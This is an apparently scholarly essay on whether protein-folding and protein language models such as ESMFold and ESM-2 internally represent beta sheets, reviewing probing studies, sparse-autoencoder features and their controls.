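A biologist's concept of a beta sheet helps to predict structures, but it also connects to other concepts, such as hydrogen bonds and evolution, and can be extended to new cases. Somebody who learned about sheets from single proteins can apply the idea to amyloid fibrils, in which strands from many separate copies of a protein stack together. Requiring all this of a component in ESMFold would be too demanding.

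Boge (2024) offers a weaker notion in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles in those tasks as a concept would, but fails to do so in some task outside the set. For example, a component might do everything that a concept of a strand could do in folding single chains, but fail on amyloid fibrils because it had never had to handle a strand whose partner is in another molecule. It would then be a proxy for "strand" relative to folding single chains.

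Boge's examples include a network that physicists trained to pick out simulated particle collisions involving a hypothetical new particle. Chang and colleagues (2018) reweighted the data so that the particle's reconstructed mass no longer distinguished these collisions from the background. In one version of the test, the network's performance fell to chance, so it had been relying on information about mass. Boge still finds it "utterly implausible" that the network had the concept of mass, because it had no conception of particles that scatter and decay. It had something that worked like the concept within this one task.

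Although the physicists' intervention succeeded, it removed information from the data rather than a component from the network, so it leaves open whether the network has a component for mass. The network could instead combine many quantities that together carry the same information, much as the table of distances carries information about sheets.

For folding networks, a proxy would satisfy claim 4, that the network uses a component for sheets. Whether it would also satisfy claim 5 depends on how broadly we define the human role. A proxy with the right boundaries would satisfy claim 5 if the role is limited to folding. If the role includes everything biologists do with sheets, no current folding network is likely to satisfy it, and that failure would be uninteresting.

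Boge also allows for networks that succeed by using features for which people have no concept. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues. In Boge's version, the network has found a real regularity that its users cannot recognise. His opening example is AlphaFold2. A researcher who checks a network's components only against "helix", "strand" and "sheet" would miss such a feature or give it the nearest familiar name.

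### The argument from shared tasks

Why would anybody expect a network to have human concepts in the first place? Freiesleben reconstructs an argument that he thinks many machine learning researchers accept:

1. Networks can now perform tasks that only humans could perform before.
2. Humans perform these tasks with concepts.
3. To perform the same tasks, a network must have developed the same concepts.

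A further claim is that networks represent human concepts in identifiable parts, often single units. Freiesleben accepts that networks work well, but finds mixed evidence that they learn human concepts and very weak evidence that single units represent them. The weakness of the single-unit evidence matters less for protein networks, where researchers mostly look for directions in activation space.

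The weakest premise is the third, because there is usually more than one way to perform a task. To tell sweaters from shoes, a network could use their overall shape, or cues that people also use, such as laces. It could also use textures that are typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an incidental detail of the dataset, such as the background. Adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer, suggest that networks do use features that people ignore. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, which these networks did not have to do in training. A flat arrow in a drawing of a protein helps biologists show one another how the chain runs, but ESMFold does not need to show this to anyone.

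For folding, the argument also fails at an earlier step, because humans had no successful method of predicting structures from sequences that the network could have rediscovered. Boge notes that this had been a hard problem for decades. In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, while the runner-up's was 2.8 Å. Biologists used sheets mainly to describe and compare structures they had already determined by experiment. Pauling and Corey predicted that beta sheets should exist, but not which proteins would contain them or where.

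Sheets could still be useful for prediction. Some older methods predicted secondary structure as a step towards the whole fold, and their limited success could have had other causes, such as too little data. The history removes a reason to expect sheets in the network, but it isn't evidence that they are absent.

### The argument from success

A better argument for human features starts from the network's own success rather than from human performance. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, adapt a well-known argument that the predictive success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. AlphaFold2 successfully predicts structures that were not in its training data. This would be very surprising if it misrepresented how sequences relate to structures, so it probably represents the relation accurately.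 The fact that training selected the network for its accuracy is not a rival explanation, because it explains how the network came about rather than why it works.

In terms of probability, success is likely given accurate representation and unlikely without it. That is not enough to make accurate representation probable, since it might have been very rare to begin with. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore also use the proportion of comparable systems that succeed. They illustrate the reasoning with scientific theories. Suppose that 90% of accurate theories succeed, 10% of inaccurate ones do, and 30% succeed overall. If p is the share of accurate theories, then

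0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3

so p is 0.25. Among the successful theories, the accurate ones make up 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 75%. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AlphaFold2, and Rowbottom and colleagues do not try to estimate them. They argue only that the AI version is as good as the original, which many philosophers reject.

Even if the argument works, it does not show that AlphaFold2 represents sheets. Rowbottom and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open how AlphaFold2 represents proteins. The imaginary network with a table of distances also represents proteins accurately, which would explain its success without sheets. To conclude that AlphaFold2 represents sheets, a defender needs a further premise, for example that the physics of the backbone makes sheets the most compact way to describe a fold.

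The argument has also changed since 2024. In the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the speaker raises two doubts about the earlier version and rebuilds the argument around "quasi-representation", which the paper *Explaining AI's successes* also uses. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) is more sceptical about generic networks, but argues that a network can represent its subject in a modest sense if theory has shaped its architecture. AlphaFold2's triangle updates look like a good example of theory shaping architecture, but they apply to helices and loops as much as to sheets.

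## Reading secondary structure out of a network's activations

The second of the five claims is that a researcher can decode beta sheets from the network's activations. Unlike the first, this claim requires looking inside the network, which researchers usually do with a linear probe.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for strands, a researcher runs proteins of known structure through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and saves the vector x for each residue at one layer. DSSP supplies a label y for each residue, 1 if it is in a strand and 0 if it isn't. The probe multiplies each entry of x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

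p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce

L = − Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

summed over the training residues. This is ordinary logistic regression. ESM-2's vectors have 2,560 entries, so a probe on them has 2,561 adjustable numbers. The weights form a direction in the space of these vectors.

The researcher then scores the probe on proteins it did not see in training. Splitting the data by residue instead would put neighbours from the same strand in both the training and test sets, so the probe could succeed by recognising proteins. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when features of ESMFold's trunk seemed to predict how mutations change a protein's stability. The AUROC fell to 0.55 once they kept all of a protein's mutations in the same set.

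AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If two strand residues score 2.1 and 0.4, and two non-strand residues score 0.9 and −1.3, the strand residue scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure does not depend on how common strands are. A probe that gives every residue the same score gets 0.5, even if it agrees with DSSP on about 80% of residues by labeling them all non-strand.

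### Early results from protein language models

Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, trained language models on up to 250 million protein sequences and no structures. They reported that linear projections of the models' vectors reveal both secondary structure and contacts, which are pairs of residues that are close together in the folded protein.

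Each attention head in a language model gives every pair of residues a weight, so its weights form a table with the same layout as a contact map. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) took the pairs that a head weighted above 0.3 and counted how many were in contact, meaning within 8 Å in space and at least six places apart on the chain. For one head in the last layer of a 12-layer model, 44.7% of these pairs were in contact, compared with 1.3% of all pairs.

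Their results for secondary structure were less striking. Attention to helices and strands was spread fairly evenly over the layers. Linear probes on the residue vectors detected secondary structure in earlier layers than they detected contacts. Their labels differ from DSSP's because they counted turns and bends as part of the beta sheet.

*Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) fits a logistic regression that predicts whether two residues are in contact from the weights that all the attention heads give the pair. For a protein of length L, the paper evaluates the L most confident predictions among pairs at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. With the language model ESM-1b, which needs only the protein's own sequence, 41.1% of these were real contacts. The figure was 39.3% for Gremlin, a standard program that infers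 contacts from an alignment of related sequences.

Later studies largely assumed that language models contain this information and examined how they store it. Several groups trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2. Liu and colleagues studied the folding trunk of ESMFold, where they could examine what it contributes beyond the language model.

### What ESMFold's trunk adds

Liu and colleagues trained each probe twice, first on the vectors from ESM-2's final layer and then on the same vectors joined to activations from the trunk. The difference in AUROC is the trunk's contribution. They used 70 residues from each protein for properties of single residues and 220 pairs for relations between two residues, and never put the same protein in both training and test data. Instead of the trunk's raw vectors, they used a version that a sparse autoencoder had rewritten with 16 active components out of thousands.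 (A language model had labelled these components automatically, but the probes didn't use the labels.)

A relation needs a probe that sees both residues. For residues i and j with ESM-2 vectors sᵢ and sⱼ, the input was

[sᵢ ; sⱼ ; sᵢ ⊙ sⱼ]

which is the two vectors followed by their entry-by-entry product.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With the trunk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between two residues | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
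| Ladder continuation | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Strands parallel or antiparallel | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Residue in a strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial in the protein's interior | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Extra inputs can change a probe's score even if they are useless. As a control, Liu and colleagues shuffled the trunk's activations among the examples, so that each residue or pair received those of another. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.010 in either direction. The gain for strand is within that range, while the gains for the three relations are far outside it.

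ESM-2 appears to identify which residues are in strands before folding starts, and the trunk appears to determine which strands pair with which, though both claims need some qualification.

A better readout might improve very little on the strand probe's AUROC of 0.961. If the probe's scores for strand and non-strand residues followed bell curves of equal width, and a fifth of residues were in strands, that AUROC would correspond to about 92% agreement with DSSP at the best cut-off. Alternative experimental structures of the same protein agree on secondary structure at about the same rate, though that figure is for three states instead of two.

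Liu and colleagues reply that burial, at 0.827, has plenty of room to improve and gains nothing either. This is a fair point, but their other results for burial complicate it. In their pilot analysis, the signal for burial grew with depth in the trunk, and elsewhere they report an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting burial among residues of the same type. The tests score burial in different ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, it is odd that a probe with access to the trunk stays at 0.827. The sparse version of the sequence representation also loses 10% to 14% of its variance, which could include some information about single residues.

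The trunk can also contain information about strands when the gain is zero, because the test measures only what the trunk adds to ESM-2. For example, the trunk could have a direction that identifies strands very well but was inherited from ESM-2.

The relation scores for ESM-2 alone probably understate what the language model has computed. Liu and colleagues gave their probe only the final residue vectors, while Rao and colleagues read contacts from attention weights. The entry-by-entry product also matches each entry of one vector only with the corresponding entry of the other. A bilinear probe can compare any entry with any other. Rao and colleagues cite one that recovered contacts from an earlier model's vectors about as well as their own method did from attention, though it needed 700 times as many training structures.

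ESMFold doesn't pass ESM-2's attention weights to the trunk. The trunk's only inputs about a particular protein are the sequence and ESM-2's vectors, so these must already contain the information about contacts in some form. The trunk turns what is implicit in two residues' separate vectors into a single vector for the pair, from which a linear probe can predict whether they are in contact. This step adds no information in the strict sense, but if it is what "computed in the trunk" means, the evidence for it is strong.

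### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe trains on labels, so a high score might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared two tasks on ELMo, an early language model for text. In the real task, probes predicted parts of speech. In the control task, they predicted a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them rather than read them from ELMo. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

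A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could learn almost anything about individual words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with hardly any loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends comparing probe accuracy against them.

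The method doesn't transfer directly to proteins. English has tens of thousands of words, but proteins have only twenty common amino acids. If a researcher gave each amino acid a random label, a linear probe could predict the labels from residue type alone, which Liu and colleagues decoded from the trunk with an AUROC of 1.0. The probe would get nearly everything right on the control task, so even a perfect feature for strands would have a selectivity of about zero.

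*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with text. A probe that looked highly selective by other tests still scored 74.48% on random tags. The paper questions whether success on such a control task comes from the probe alone, since the representation may help by encoding each word's identity.

The small training set is a better argument against memorisation in protein models. Rao and colleagues trained their regression on only 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842. With a single training protein, long-range precision fell only from 41.1% to 39.2%. They also used the regression only to pick the best attention head, then read contacts directly from that head without the regression's weights. This gave a precision of 29.3%, close to the 31.3% that Gremlin achieved with alignments built from ESM-1b's training sequences. A regression can learn very little about how proteins fold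 from one protein, so ESM-1b must have already learned most of the information needed to predict contacts.

Researchers should also check whether a probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. Rives and colleagues compare representations before and after training because networks with random weights can produce useful features. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network that mixed information from neighbouring words identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below a probe on the trained network. For the same reason, an untrained ESM-2 would be a sensible baseline when probing for strands.

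### Probes that read the type of residue

A probe could do better than chance simply by recognising amino acids that favour strands. How much better depends on their strand propensity, which is how often they occur in strands relative to the average residue. Chou and Fasman's widely used tables from the 1970s give about 1.7 for valine and 1.6 for isoleucine. If 20% of all residues are in strands, then about 34% of valines and 32% of isoleucines are. Vig and colleagues report that valine makes up 6.8% of residues in their data and isoleucine 5.6%.

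Consider a rule that calls every valine and isoleucine a strand residue, and nothing else. It flags 12.4% of residues. The fraction of all residues that it flags correctly is

0.068 × 0.34 + 0.056 × 0.32 ≈ 0.041

so its precision and recall are

- precision = 0.041 / 0.124 ≈ 33%
- recall = 0.041 / 0.20 ≈ 21%

The rule is right more often than a random guess, which would have a precision of 20%, but it misses four out of five strand residues. Its AUROC is about 0.55. Ranking all twenty amino acids by their Chou–Fasman propensities raises this to about 0.64. Residue type alone therefore cannot explain a score of 0.961.

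For other properties, residue type can explain much of a feature's score. N-linked glycosylation, for example, attaches a sugar to asparagine, and Liu and colleagues found that residue type alone predicts annotated glycosylation sites with an AUROC of 0.972. The trunk feature that seemed best at detecting these sites scored 0.950, but its score fell to 0.563 when they compared only residues of the same type within the same protein, so it was mostly detecting asparagine. When they chose the feature by this stricter test, they got a different one, which scored 0.782. They don't report this control for strands.

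A simple control for a strand probe is to shuffle the strand labels within each amino acid type and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. After shuffling, 34% of valines are still labeled as strand, but nothing about a particular valine predicts its label. The second probe can learn only the rate for each amino acid, so it should score about 0.64, and the gap between the two probes measures how much of the first probe's score comes from context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same design in language models, where the suspected shortcut is a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average.

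A strand at the surface of a protein often alternates between oily and water-attracting residues, because every other side chain faces the interior. A probe could pick up this pattern in the neighbouring residues from ESM-2's vectors, even if the network hasn't represented a strand. The probe should therefore be compared with a baseline probe that sees only the letters of the surrounding residues. This baseline is hard to beat, since specialised programs already predict secondary structure well from a single sequence.

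Residue type can also distort comparisons between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe relies on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. Similarly, a strand probe might do worse in deeper layers because they carry less information about amino acids.

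### Probes that read distances

If a network encodes distances, a probe can decode any feature that those distances define. Lu and colleagues trained linear probes on the pair representation to predict the distance between Cα atoms, and later used the probes' directions for steering. In the late blocks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, the probes reached an R² of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

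For contacts, the consequence is exact. Suppose that a probe predicts the distance between two residues as

d = w · z + b

where z is their vector in the pair representation. Two residues are in contact if d is below 8 Å, or in other words if 8 − b − w · z is positive. This is a linear probe for contact, and it uses the same direction with the sign reversed. A high score for contacts is therefore almost the same finding as a high score for distances. It isn't separate evidence that the network has a category of contact.

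Strand pairing is almost as easy to read from distances alone, which are all the imaginary network stores. Two residues that are far apart along the chain but only 5.5 Å apart in space are probably in a sheet, because the backbones of packed helices are usually further apart than that.

Liu and colleagues controlled for distance when they tested for strand orientation. They took residues paired across two strands, at similar distances, and asked whether the strands were parallel or antiparallel. The average distance differed by only 0.05 Å between the two groups. Distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.511, while ESM-2 with the trunk reached 0.959. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, 0.862 for ESM-2 and 0.965 for the trunk's pair code.) The pair representation must therefore contain more than the distance between the two residues.

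This is the best of the probe results for sheets, but the distances of neighbouring pairs could still explain it. If residues i and j face each other on parallel strands, then i + 1 faces j + 1, and they are about 5 Å apart. On antiparallel strands, i + 1 faces j − 1 instead, so j + 1 is two steps further along. With 3.3 Å per step and 5.5 Å between the strands, the distance from i + 1 to j + 1 is

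√(6.6² + 5.5²) ≈ 8.6 Å

The orientation can therefore be determined almost perfectly from a table of distances, as long as the probe's input includes the neighbouring entries. The triangle updates could well add that information to the vector for i and j. A stronger baseline would also give the distance-only probe these neighbouring distances.

### What a probe result supports

A positive result, with the controls above, supports the claim that secondary structure can be decoded from the network's activations. That is enough to justify using those activations in a secondary-structure predictor, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the direction the probe found. Vig and colleagues call their own analyses "purely associative" for this reason. The direction may also correspond to a category with different boundaries from the human-defined one, as with the imaginary detector for extended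 stretches.

We can conclude even less from a probe that fails. Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict the distance between two residues from ESM-2's final vectors, and got an R² of −0.11. Guessing the average every time would have scored 0, so the probe had fitted patterns in the training proteins that did not hold in new ones. But the trunk starts from almost the same vectors, and a probe on the sparse version of its pair representation at the last block reached an R² of 0.69. The information was therefore already in ESM-2's vectors, but in a form that the first probe could not use.

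Negative results are stronger evidence when probes can easily read other properties from the same vectors, and when larger probes with more training data also fail. Even then, the information could be somewhere the researcher didn't look, as contacts were in the attention weights. Larger probes also raise the first objection again, that the probe may be working out the property itself. The folding trunk is in effect a very large probe on ESM-2, trained on millions of structures, so ESMFold's accuracy doesn't show that ESM-2 alone had already folded the protein.

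## Looking for beta-sheet features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe depends on the labels that a researcher gives it. To test the third claim, that some component of the network's own representation corresponds to beta sheets, researchers need to break the activations into components without using labels. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector by combining a few of thousands of learned components. They compare these components with biological labels only after training.

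A sparse autoencoder has its own training objective, so if none of its components corresponds to beta strands, the cause could be the autoencoder rather than the network under study.

### How the autoencoder works

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and a vector of 320 numbers for each residue. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a residue's vector x into 10,240 numbers:

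f = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry fᵢ is the activity of one component, and the matrix W has 320 weights for each of them, or about 3.3 million in all. The decoder then tries to rebuild x:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here c is a constant vector, and dᵢ is the component's dictionary vector, a list of 320 numbers that gives its direction in ESM-2's activations. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used the same dimensions and trained their autoencoders to reduce

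L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds a vector from a few components.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows how this can recover superposed features. If an autoencoder has three components whose directions match those features, and only the second feature is present, the projections onto the other two directions are negative. ReLU sets them to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the second component alone.

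The penalty also pushes activities below the values that best rebuild x. If a single component with a dictionary vector of length one can rebuild x exactly at an activity of 1, training will settle on 1 − λ/2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, this gives 0.95. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activities for each residue and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder for ESMC, a more recent protein language model with 6 billion parameters, keeps 64 of 16,384 components, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

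Simon and Zou trained their sparse autoencoders on 5 million protein sequences, without structures or labels. Some later designs, such as *ProtSAE* (2025), use annotations during training, which makes a match with those annotations less informative. When Simon and Zou put the reconstructed vectors back into ESM-2, it kept at least 98% of its ability to predict hidden residues, where 0% is its performance with that layer set to zero.

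### Matching a component to a label

Simon and Zou took their labels from Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt. They scaled each component's activity so that its maximum was 1, chose a threshold, and counted the component as active on every residue above it. They could then compare the active residues with the labelled ones. Precision is the share of active residues that have the label, recall is the share of labelled residues on which the component is active, and

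F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a protein has 100 residues, 20 of which are in four beta strands of five residues each. A component is active on 12 residues, nine of which are in strands. Its precision is 9/12 = 0.75, its recall is 9/20 = 0.45, and its F1 is 0.56. A component active on every residue would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

InterPLM calculates recall differently, by domain instead of by residue. One of its components marks two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was always right on the 45 such enzymes in the test set, but its recall by residue was 0.011 because the labelled domain is hundreds of residues long. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the component was active anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1.

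This is reasonable for a domain, but much too lenient for strands. If the component in the example were active on only four residues, one in each strand, its F1 would be a perfect 1, compared with 0.33 under the ordinary definition. Even the rule from the previous section that calls every valine and isoleucine a strand residue would do fairly well. It has a precision of 33% and finds 21% of strand residues, which gives an ordinary F1 of 0.26. If we treat the residues of a six-residue strand as independent, the chance that at least one is a valine or isoleucine is

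1 − 0.79⁶ ≈ 0.76

Using this as the recall raises F1 to 0.46. Simon and Zou count a match when F1 exceeds 0.5, so a component that tracked two amino acids would nearly qualify as a strand detector.

### Barrels and hairpins, but no general strand

Simon and Zou tested 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They chose each threshold and pairing on 25,000 proteins and checked the result on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 components matched at least one concept and together covered up to 143 concepts. For ESM-2's own neurons, the corresponding figures were 46 and 15. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, gives 2,309 components instead of 2,548, possibly from the later journal version.

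Beta strands were among the annotations they tested but are not in their list of matched concepts. The list has two entries related to sheets. One is "beta-hairpin", which comes from a database field for short patterns with a known function, so it covers only particular hairpins. The other is the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. A beta barrel is a sheet that curves round until its first and last strands meet.

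Three components matched this barrel, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou found that the first was specific to these receptors, while the other two also responded to other beta barrels. If those two activated on every receptor, their scores imply precisions of about 66% and 44%, which means much of their activity was on other proteins. They are the closest thing in InterPLM to a feature that covers sheets from different families, and this breadth lowers their scores on the database label.

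A component that matches a barrel label may not respond to strands, because the labelled domain also includes the loops between them. Simon and Zou had a language model describe the most specific of the three components, and it wrote that the component responds to the loops outside the cell. Another component responded to a beta helix, in which the chain winds in a wide coil and forms short strands that stack into sheets. This component was active in proteins with quite different functions, but Swiss-Prot had no label for it.

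The lack of a match for strands could also be due to gaps in Swiss-Prot's annotations. Swiss-Prot marks strands only in proteins with an experimental structure, and most of its proteins have none. Correctly detecting a strand in an unmarked protein therefore counts as a false positive. If one strand in ten were marked, a perfect strand detector would have a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. Its F1 would exceed 0.5 only if more than a third of all strands were marked. Helices and turns, which Swiss-Prot annotates in the same way, are also missing from the list of matches. We therefore can't tell from InterPLM whether ESM-2 8M has a general strand component.

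Setlur and colleagues avoided this gap by using predicted structures from the AlphaFold database. For each component, they trained a classifier to predict where the component would be active, using 44 numbers that describe a window of 21 residues. These numbers include backbone curvature and twist, contacts, and amino acid composition. They found that local geometry predicted the activity of many components better than chance, and could distinguish components that had the same database label. This is evidence that some components track shape more finely than family labels do. But the geometry that predicts a component's activity may not be that of a strand, and the classifier could also use amino acid composition. Running DSSP on the same structures would directly test for strands.

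Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA, and its developers report autoencoder components that respond to DNA coding for alpha helices and for beta sheets. This would be surprising in a model trained on neither proteins nor structures, but a simpler explanation needs to be ruled out. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, and whenever the second letter is T, the amino acid is phenylalanine, leucine, isoleucine, methionine or valine. In Chou and Fasman's tables, all five are more common in beta strands than the average residue. A component that responded to T as the second letter would therefore show some preference for sheets.

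Another Evo 2 component was less reliable in an outside test than a few good examples would have suggested. Its developers had linked it to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the component marked them cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After further processing, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the true labels, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The component clearly carries information about prophages, but its uneven results are a reason for caution about the sheet component, which needs a similar test on proteins its developers did not choose.

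### Why the components are so often narrow

Several studies have found components that are specific to protein families. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic and family-specific features. According to MIT News, a 2025 autoencoder study in *PNAS* by Onkar Gujral and colleagues found that components most often encoded protein family and certain functions, such as metabolic processes.

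This resembles the imaginary network with 200 strand detectors, one for each family. However, a network with a single direction for strands could give the same result, because training an autoencoder for sparsity encourages it to split that direction into several features.

Suppose the network represents "strand" with a direction s and "antibody" with a direction a, at right angles and each of length one. The vector for a strand residue in an antibody is then s + a. An autoencoder with a separate component for each direction would need both at an activity of 1 to rebuild this vector, for a total activity of 2. A single component for "strand in an antibody", with the dictionary vector (s + a)/√2, would rebuild it with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. (Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors, because training could otherwise lower the penalty on total activity by making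 the vectors longer and the activities smaller.) Under a TopK rule, the combined component uses one of the k places instead of two.

With 200 families and three states (helix, strand and coil), the general version would need 203 components and the combined version 600. An autoencoder with 10,240 components has room for either, and the loss is lower with the combined version.

The required sparsity also discourages a component as common as "strand". Setlur and colleagues report that a typical component is active on about 1% of the residues in a protein. Since strands make up about 20% of residues, such a component could cover at most 5% of them. In the ESMC autoencoder, 64 of 16,384 components are active at a time, so the average component is active on 0.4% of residues. A general strand component would have to be active about fifty times as often. This is possible, since 0.4% is only an average,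 but the component would take up one of the 64 places at every strand residue.

One way to look for a general direction is to average the dictionary vectors of the narrow components. In the example, suppose that 200 components have vectors (s + a₁)/√2, (s + a₂)/√2 and so on, with the family directions all at right angles to one another. Every vector contains s, but each family direction appears only once, so the average points almost exactly along s (cosine 0.998). If the network had only separate detectors with nothing in common, their average would not also pick out strands in a new family.

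InterPLM provides a hint of such shared structure. When Simon and Zou grouped components by their dictionary vectors, the receptor detector and the two broader barrel detectors fell into the same group. But all three respond to the same receptors, so their vectors could be similar without sharing a direction for sheets.

### Controls with random weights

Simon and Zou matched more autoencoder components than neurons to labels partly because there were more to test, with 10,240 components and only 320 neurons in each layer. They matched 2,548 components (25%) and 46 neurons (14% of a layer). The components matched 143 concepts and the neurons matched 15, which is a larger difference than in the percentages, but the autoencoder also had 32 times as many candidates.

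A control with random weights addresses this. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the result, with the same number of components. None of the components matched a biological concept, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned and not only on the number of candidates. (The control was slightly less favourable than the main experiment, because they tried six training settings per layer instead of 20.)

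The shuffled network still produced hundreds of components that matched a single type of amino acid. This requires no learning, because each type enters the network as its own vector. Even an untrained network would therefore yield a component for valine, which is common in strands, and under InterPLM's lenient recall, amino acid type alone can bring a strand score close to the threshold. A convincing strand component should score higher than the best single-amino-acid component from a shuffled network on the same proteins.

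In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) randomised the autoencoder rather than the network as a control. RumiFold is a chat model that they trained to predict protein structures. They trained TopK autoencoders, with 16,384 components and 64 active at a time, on the part of the model's internal state that it uses to answer questions about a protein. A component received a label only if it predicted that label on new proteins better than an untrained autoencoder of the same size could. Of the trained components, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained autoencoder. If the untrained figure is a fair estimate of chance matches, about one label in twelve is accidental.

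Lu, Bau and Jin included secondary structure among the 562 residue-level concepts in their comparison, but they report no strand component. They report that most of the labelled components detect a protein family or domain and respond at only a handful of positions in any one protein. Roughly 1% detect a particular kind of residue. The best of these detects histidines that bind ubiquinone, a small molecule that carries electrons, with an F1 of 0.96. Others detect signal peptides (0.68) and cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75).

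A larger share of components, 21.3%, had a label in ESMC, which provides RumiFold's input. Training the model to fold therefore did not make its internal state easier to describe in Swiss-Prot's terms overall, but it did produce more components for functional sites. Of 69 types of active site, 13 had their own component after this training, compared with 7 in the ESMC input. Lu, Bau and Jin note that missing annotations count as negatives, which makes their scores lower bounds. Their comparison with an untrained autoencoder is less sensitive to missing annotations than a fixed threshold of 0.5, because the same annotations are missing for both autoencoders.

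### Model size, dictionary size and random seeds

ESM-2 8M is poorly suited to finding beta-sheet features because it is the worst model in its family at predicting hidden residues, and ESMFold uses the version with 3 billion parameters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) trained autoencoders on both models. Each autoencoder had 20,480 components, with about 100 active at a time. The paper used InterPLM's method to match these components to 476 Swiss-Prot concepts.

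| | 8M, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 3B, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts matched (of 476) | 95 | 72 | 233 | 233 |
| Component–concept pairs | 844 | 287 | 2,461 | 2,677 |
| Domains matched (of 256) | 72 | 50 | 195 | 193 |
| Motifs matched (of 37) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The larger model matches more than twice as many concepts as the smaller one with either type of autoencoder. Most of the gain is in domains, which are usually specific to one family or a group of related families. Short motifs remain mostly unmatched. These results suggest that larger models have better detectors for families, but give little reason to expect a component that detects strands in general.

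A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its components and divides them into nested groups. It is trained to reconstruct the vector from the first group alone, then from the first two together, and so on, and the loss is the sum of the errors. The first group is too small to have a separate component for the strands of every protein family, which counteracts the tendency towards splitting. If ESM-2 has a general direction for strands, it would therefore most likely appear in the first group. The totals in the table don't test this, because they count matches anywhere in the dictionary.

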